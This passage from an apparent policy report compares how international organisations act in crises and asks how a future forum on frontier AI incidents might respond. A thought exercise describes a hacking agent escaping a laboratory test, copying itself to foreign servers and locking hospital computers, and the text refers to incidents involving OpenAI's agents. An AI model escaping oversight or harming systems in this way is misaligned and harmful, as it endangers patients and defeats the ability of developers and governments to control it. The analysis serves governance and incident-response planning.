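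Tyler Pratt's *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018) deals more directly with hand-over. Pratt collected more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations working on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring, and looked for passages in which one organisation accepted another's authority. Organisations that deferred to each other tended to specialise in different parts of the problem, so deference was partly a sensible division of labour. But organisations with weaker members also tended to defer to organisations with more powerful members. The European Community's requests to the UN in 1991 fit both patterns to some extent, since the UN could offer peacekeepers and had the backing of the great powers on its Security Council. Most of Pratt's documents concern routine rule-making, however, and organisations may behave differently under time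 pressure.

Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra, in *COVID-19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* (2021), compared how 75 organisations responded to the pandemic, a shock that hit them all at once. Some did very little, while others used the pandemic to take on new tasks. Organisations with more capable bureaucracies were better placed to expand in this way. This fits the OSCE's experience in March 2014, when its staff had planned a mission while the ambassadors were still arguing. The finding may not apply to the worst disputes, though, because a pandemic does not set members against each other the way a war between two of them does.

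### When a crisis makes a body stronger

Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argues that a serious crisis doesn't always take power away from international bodies, although the case narratives can leave that impression. *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019) examines the UN Security Council after the attacks of September 2001, the European Union in the euro crisis and the World Health Organization (WHO) in two epidemics. In an emergency, an organisation may claim powers that its rules never gave it, and its members may later make these powers permanent or take them back. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks the result depends largely on who argues more convincingly about whether the measures were proportionate, the organisation's defenders or its critics.

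The WHO's response to SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that spread from southern China in 2003, is the best example. The organisation issued global alerts and advised travellers to postpone trips to places such as Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto, although no treaty had clearly given it the power to do so. It did not wait for the governments concerned to agree, and Canada protested strongly.

The members could have punished the WHO for this, but in 2005 they wrote much of the practice into the revised International Health Regulations. Under these rules the director-general decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general must consult the affected state and a committee of experts, but the state cannot veto the decision. The WHO may also use reports from non-governmental sources, which makes an outbreak harder to hide.

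This power lets the WHO raise the alarm but gives it little control over the response. The recommendations that go with an emergency are not binding. The expert committee was divided when it first met over COVID-19 in January 2020, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 30 January. Many governments then restricted travel, although the WHO had advised against it. The WHO could send investigators into China only on terms that China accepted, and in July 2021 China rejected its plan for a second phase of research into the origins of the virus.

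Speed also affects the advice itself. Eijking (2026) argues in *Time frames* that expertise produced to meet a demand for timely knowledge differs in substance from other expertise. A committee that has to advise within days cannot wait for the evidence a normal scientific review would require, so its judgement is easier to attack later. In response to the pandemic, the WHO's members kept the alarm and gave the organisation a new power in 2024 by amending the Regulations to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The pandemic also led President Trump to order the United States, the WHO's most powerful member, to leave the following January.

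The table has smaller examples of the same growth. The OPCW gained the power to name attackers because of the chemical attacks in Syria, and the war in Yugoslavia led the CSCE to adopt consensus minus one. In each case the members added a power to investigate, warn or exclude, but not the means to make a great power comply.

### What the choice of cases hides

The seven cases were chosen for their different outcomes, but they are also all famous. A crisis that a consensus body settles quietly in its first week leads to few memoirs and no parliamentary inquiry, so it is unlikely to be included in a comparison. Relying on famous cases therefore probably makes consensus bodies look weaker than they are.

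The sixteen rows are not independent of each other, so they contain much less evidence than sixteen unrelated crises would. Three concern ASEAN, three concern ECOWAS, and the United States had some part in most. The intervention in Libya may also have changed how some governments voted on Syria.

Hindsight also makes Voeten's theory hard to test, because a threat is easy to call credible once the threatened party has given in. A fair test would require judging each outside option from documents written before the outcome, and nobody has done this for these cases.

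The larger studies have the same problem. Hardt's data contain only operations that took place, so a mission that a single member blocked permanently is missing from the data rather than counted as slow. Hansen and colleagues examine only disputes that an organisation tried to settle, which leaves out those it did not take up, such as East Timor, on which ASEAN stayed silent. Neither study can therefore show how common blockage is.

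Comparisons within one body are more reliable, because the members and the rule stay nearly the same. Comparing ECOWAS's responses in Niger and Benin can show what difference a free president makes, and comparing the two Thai–Cambodian ceasefires can do the same for an unsettled tariff. Neither comparison can show the effect of the voting rule, because it did not change. Only the OPCW moved from consensus to voting during a crisis, after the great powers had already fallen out. It is therefore the only direct evidence on what a different rule would do, and the split between the great powers is an obvious rival explanation for what happened there.

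## How an international forum on frontier AI would probably behave

No international forum is yet responsible for frontier AI incidents, so the voting rule, staff and membership of any future forum are undecided. Proposals for one mostly cover standards and testing, with much less on what should happen when members disagree about an ongoing incident.

### Altman's forum and the price of access

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all called for a US-led coalition on AI rules at the G7 summit in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman gave the most detailed version in the Financial Times two weeks later, proposing a US-led forum that would set standards, assess AI's capabilities and dangers, and open the technology to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (quoted in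 SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). Countries that adopted the standards would get stable access to the most advanced models, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026).

Access to American models would give the forum a kind of pressure that the OSCE and the African Union never had, because countries that rely on those models would have a lot to lose by breaking the rules. But nobody could credibly threaten to deprive the United States of its own models. If an American company's agent damaged hospitals abroad, the injured country would have to complain to a forum led by the state that controls its supply of AI.

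OpenAI has changed its mind about who should belong to such a forum, or at least described the membership differently to different audiences. In May its policy chief, Chris Lehane, suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In June he told reporters about a forum for "different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*.

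In September OpenAI returned to the subject in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The plan includes common severity levels for incidents, thresholds for reporting them and secure channels between governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. It would not automatically bring in licences or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. In a separate statement, OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. That comes closer to the question of control, but the promise does not cover who would make the decision.

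### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The countries were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. Canada published a different list, which has only six governments but adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil-society organisations, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The declaration remains open to new signatories.

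The signatories called rapid alert systems "essential" and saw value in a shared way of classifying incidents. They committed to nothing more formal, agreeing only on "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The developers promised to build ways to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use, but no government or international body gained the right to order a shutdown.

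The declaration has no voting rule and no deadline for sending an alert. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties either. If the signatories disagreed about an incident, each would act under its own laws. Some may prefer this, since Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

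### Starting without the great powers, or waiting for a crisis

In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency started by a coalition of willing states. The agency would support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments regulate, and give them a trusted place to share information about serious risks. It would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall regard the United States and China as indispensable in the long run but would not let either hold the project "hostage at the outset".

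This would leave the agency without the two governments most likely to object, but they are also the two that can compel most leading AI companies. Chesterman and Hall do not describe any emergency powers for the agency, so in a dispute it could collect and publish evidence but would then depend on others to act.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at the British think tank Chatham House doubt that governments will agree on much until a crisis forces them to. They advise governments to draft treaties in advance and adopt them when a crisis makes agreement possible. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbon gases, which the United States had drafted years before there was enough support to pass it. They also recommend giving national AI safety institutes formal mandates to respond to crises, with trigger conditions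 set beforehand.

Wilkinson and colleagues rely on private channels between governments and between experts during the emergency itself, because they expect consensus bodies to be too slow. The governments with the best contacts would therefore win any disagreement among members. Countries outside those channels might see the prepared treaty only after others had chosen which parts to use.

ASEAN has gone further than most regional bodies by creating an AI Safety Network, with a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. The network's announced tasks are training, help with regulation and "safeguard measures", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). These tasks don't include responding to emergencies, so ASEAN's annual chair would probably have to take the initiative, as it did in the Thai–Cambodian border conflict.

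### November's decisions and the meetings ahead

The summits after the Paris meeting produced several statements on AI but no forum. On 15 November, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration about helping small firms use AI. It encourages voluntary rules under national law, as Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* reports. Two days later, Japan and ASEAN launched an AI safety and security partnership, according to Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed*.

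At the APEC meeting on 19 November, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi told him that the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement covers armies' deliberate use of AI and would not help with an agent that escaped from a civilian laboratory.

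The G20 summit in Miami follows in December, and Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance moves to New York that year, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) judged the UN's new AI bodies "mostly powerless" but able to influence what governments discuss. A decision seems more likely at the G20, because the United States and China both attend at the highest level.

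### A thought exercise: hospitals in a third country

In a hypothetical case, an American laboratory is testing how well an agent can hack. The agent escapes the test, copies itself to rented servers abroad and locks the computers of twelve hospitals in a country other than the United States or China.

The injured country blames the laboratory and wants every copy of the underlying model switched off until its own experts have inspected it. The United States suspects that criminals hijacked the agent, and wants to stop only the test. China wants to see the logs of what the agent did.

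Three possible arrangements are a forum that decides everything by consensus, a forum whose staff may raise an alarm without a vote, and a US–China channel with no forum at all. All three countries belong to the forum in the first two versions. The basic facts about control are the same in each:

| | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the logs?** | The laboratory has the agent's logs and the hospitals have their own network records | The same, plus the firm that rents out the servers | The same, plus American investigators |
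| **Who can order a shutdown?** | The laboratory, on its own machines | The laboratory; the server firm and its government for the copies abroad | The same, plus the US government if it has a legal basis |
| **Who can compel the laboratory?** | Nobody in practice | The US government, if it knows | The US government and courts; other countries only through the business it does there |

The American government's legal power is less certain than the events of June suggest. The export controls it used that month restrict foreigners' access to a model, and may not cover an agent running in an American company's own test. An informal request from the government would probably be enough, but the injured country could not count on the government to make one.

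In the first hour, hospital staff see locked screens and probably assume that criminals want a ransom. OpenAI needed about a week in July to discover what its agents had done, so the laboratory may know nothing. The consensus forum has no incident to discuss. If the injured country reports the attack, the other forum's staff can warn hospitals elsewhere, but they cannot yet say who or what is responsible. The US and China do not use their channel because neither country has been hit.

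Suppose, optimistically, that the laboratory recognises its agent by the evening of the first day and stops the test. The copies on the rented servers keep running until somebody cuts them off. In the consensus forum, the injured country asks for an emergency meeting. The United States asks for time to establish the facts, and it can object to the agenda if others insist on going ahead.

Staff who can issue warnings without a vote can publish the addresses of the rented servers and the signs of an infection, so that other hospitals can block the agent. The choice of forum matters most at this stage, because a warning on the first day could prevent further harm. A wrong warning would also do the most damage at this stage, because governments would have a reason to ignore the next one if a criminal gang turned out to be responsible.

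American officials might use the channel to tell Beijing that the agent could reach Chinese systems and that nobody had sent it. That call could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not help the hospitals.

During the first week, after the agent has stopped, the argument shifts to the underlying model, which millions of people use. In the consensus forum, the United States blocks the injured country's proposal, or members reduce it to a statement that expresses concern and welcomes the American inquiry. Washington then bypasses the forum by deciding alone whether the model stays online. The forum may later ratify safety conditions that Washington has settled with the laboratory.

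If it had an independent staff, the forum could also publish an interim account based on the hospitals' records and whatever the laboratory had released. Even if the United States rejected the account, other governments could use it to justify suspending the model in their public services, which would cost the laboratory money. If the only channel were between the United States and China, the two powers might compare findings and announce joint terms, and the injured country might learn the terms from the news.

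The exercise assumes an uncooperative home state, but the United States might invite foreign investigators to reassure its companies' customers. It might also overreact and switch the whole model off, as happened in June, and hospitals that use it for ordinary work would then complain. A consensus forum would probably be useful when the home state wanted help and have little influence otherwise.

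### The duty to notify after Chernobyl

A treaty can require a government to tell others about an accident without letting them decide what to do about it. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radiation. The IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it came into force a month later.

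The convention covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then details such as the presumed cause and the measures it is taking. Every member names a contact point that other governments can reach at any hour. Notification of accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary.

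Governments agreed so quickly partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the subject in 1985, which supports Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to prepare drafts early. The convention also required little of them. It left the Soviet Union in charge of its reactor, and it has no penalties for a state that fails to report an accident.

An AI version could copy the contact points, the list of required facts and the duty to report before harm is certain. It would also need a threshold for reporting. A sensible one seems to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to the systems of a foreign government or hospital, even if it causes no damage. That would produce more reports than a rule limited to serious damage, but it would have covered the intrusion into Australia's data portal.

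The harder problem is that a government may not know about an incident, and so cannot report it. States usually license and inspect their reactors, and anyone downwind can measure radiation that crosses a border. But an AI agent's tracks may look like those of an ordinary hacker, and the logs that identify it belong to a company. Each home state would first have to require its AI companies to report incidents to it, and even then a company could not report an incident if it had not recognised the agent as its own.

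### Voting and the independent alarm

Majority voting would help a forum more with investigation than with enforcement. Two-thirds of the OPCW's voting members gave its staff the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks, over Russia's objection. ECOWAS also decided to send troops to Niger, but nobody carried out the decision. In the hospital case, a majority could send experts to examine the hospitals' computers, because the affected country would let them in, but it could not switch off servers in the United States.

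A forum that claimed the power to order shutdowns by majority vote would probably never have the United States as a member. It therefore makes sense to keep consensus for demands on a particular government, and to let staff or a majority decide on warnings and fact-finding. The WTO offers another possibility for expert reports. Its members adopt the findings of a dispute panel unless there is a consensus against them, so a single objector cannot block a report. (A losing government could still appeal, and since the appeal body stopped working, an appeal has left the case unresolved.)

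A forum should also let an investigation run until it is finished, so that a home state cannot end it by refusing to renew it, as Russia did with the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine.

The WHO can already raise an alarm that the affected state cannot veto, and an AI forum could do the same. The alarm would work better if staff kept it separate from any finding of blame, as the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria did with its findings on chemical weapons use. An AI forum could describe an attack on the first day and leave for later any dispute over whether an agent had been hijacked. The injured country might find this frustrating, but hospitals elsewhere need the warning before they need to know who was responsible.

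### Staff, home states and the terms of a hand-over

Technical staff made the OSCE faster in 2014 and gave the OPCW something the two great powers lacked in Syria. An AI forum would need people who can read an agent's logs and work with hospital engineers at night. National safety institutes employ many of the likely candidates. Chesterman and Hall propose building their agency on the international network of these institutes, and the Paris signatories also give that network a role.

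Experts lent to the forum by governments would still work for those governments. An American specialist might know the most about an American model but be the person the injured country trusts least. Teams drawn from several countries would help, and so would a rule, agreed in advance, that a company must preserve its logs after any suspected incident. Without the logs, even a large and independent staff could do little more than study the damage.

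This makes the home state's membership valuable, but membership also gives it the veto. American companies signed the Paris Declaration without their government, which suggests a partial way round the problem. They could in principle share logs directly with Britain or Canada. But Washington showed in June how much power it has over what these companies provide to foreigners, so the arrangement would last only as long as Washington did not object.

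The Financial Stability Board's crisis management groups for big banks may be a better model. A similar group for each leading AI developer could include its home government and the countries that host its servers or depend most on its models. Members would discuss shutdown plans and learn whom to call before anything went wrong. Such planning has limits. In the Credit Suisse crisis, the Swiss chose a different solution from the one the bank's group had planned. The injured country in the exercise might also have too small a market to get a seat.

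The forum will sometimes have to ask a stronger state to take over, for example to trace copies of an agent across several countries. The resolution on East Timor, unlike the Arab League's request on Libya, set out how the force would report and what would replace it. An AI forum could write similar terms in advance, including what the lead state must report, how it shares evidence with the injured country, and when the task returns to the forum. A great power may ignore these terms, but other states could object more easily to its breaking terms it had accepted than to its exceeding a vague request.

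### Speed, private control and attribution

An AI incident could be over before diplomats meet. NATO's members had days to prepare for the intervention in Libya, and even the Swiss authorities had from Wednesday to Sunday to save Credit Suisse. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, and nobody outside OpenAI could have connected it to the company by then. A fast incident favours whoever can act without others' approval, usually the company first and then its home state. It also makes rules agreed in advance more valuable, because a forum would not have time to write them during the incident.

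Private companies own both the AI systems that could cause an incident and the means of responding to one. Syria's government controlled the chemical weapons it promised to give up, but a government that promises to stop an AI agent may have to find out from a company which machines the agent is running on. Some models are beyond anyone's control because their developers have published them for download, so the Paris signatories had good reason to limit their promise to models "within their control".

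Attribution may take longer than the crisis itself. Investigators took six months to hold Syria responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, even though they knew what kind of weapon had been used. Members of an AI forum could disagree about whether there had been an AI incident at all. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can examine aircraft and nuclear plants, but can see little of how companies train models inside data centres. A home state can exploit this uncertainty, though it may also be right to ask for better evidence.

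### Whether wars are a fair comparison

Most of the historical cases are wars or coups, in which somebody wanted the harm to happen. Serbia's leaders wanted territory, and Niger's junta wanted to stay in power. No party in the hospital exercise, including the laboratory and the United States, wants the hospitals to fail. One could argue from this difference that members would cooperate quickly on an AI accident, and that the record of the OSCE or the African Union is a poor guide to how they would behave.

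The objection is strong for the first day of an incident. Governments that share an interest in stopping an agent do not need peacekeepers or an ultimatum, so the lessons about armies mostly do not apply. The objection is weaker for the following week, when the home state may want to protect trade secrets, limit its company's liability and keep its best model in use. China refused further research into the origins of the virus even though the pandemic was not a war, and the Swiss decided what to do about Credit Suisse themselves even though nobody wanted the bank to collapse.

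The kind of harm may matter more than whether anyone intended it. Wilkinson and colleagues think lasting agreements are most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers about equally, its cause is clear, and the field already has trusted experts and institutions. The hospital case does not meet most of these conditions, because the damage falls on a third country and the cause is in dispute. An agent that disabled hospitals in Ohio and Guangdong on the same night would give the United States and China a much better reason to cooperate. Other countries might then get a forum with real powers, but the two governments would probably write its rules.
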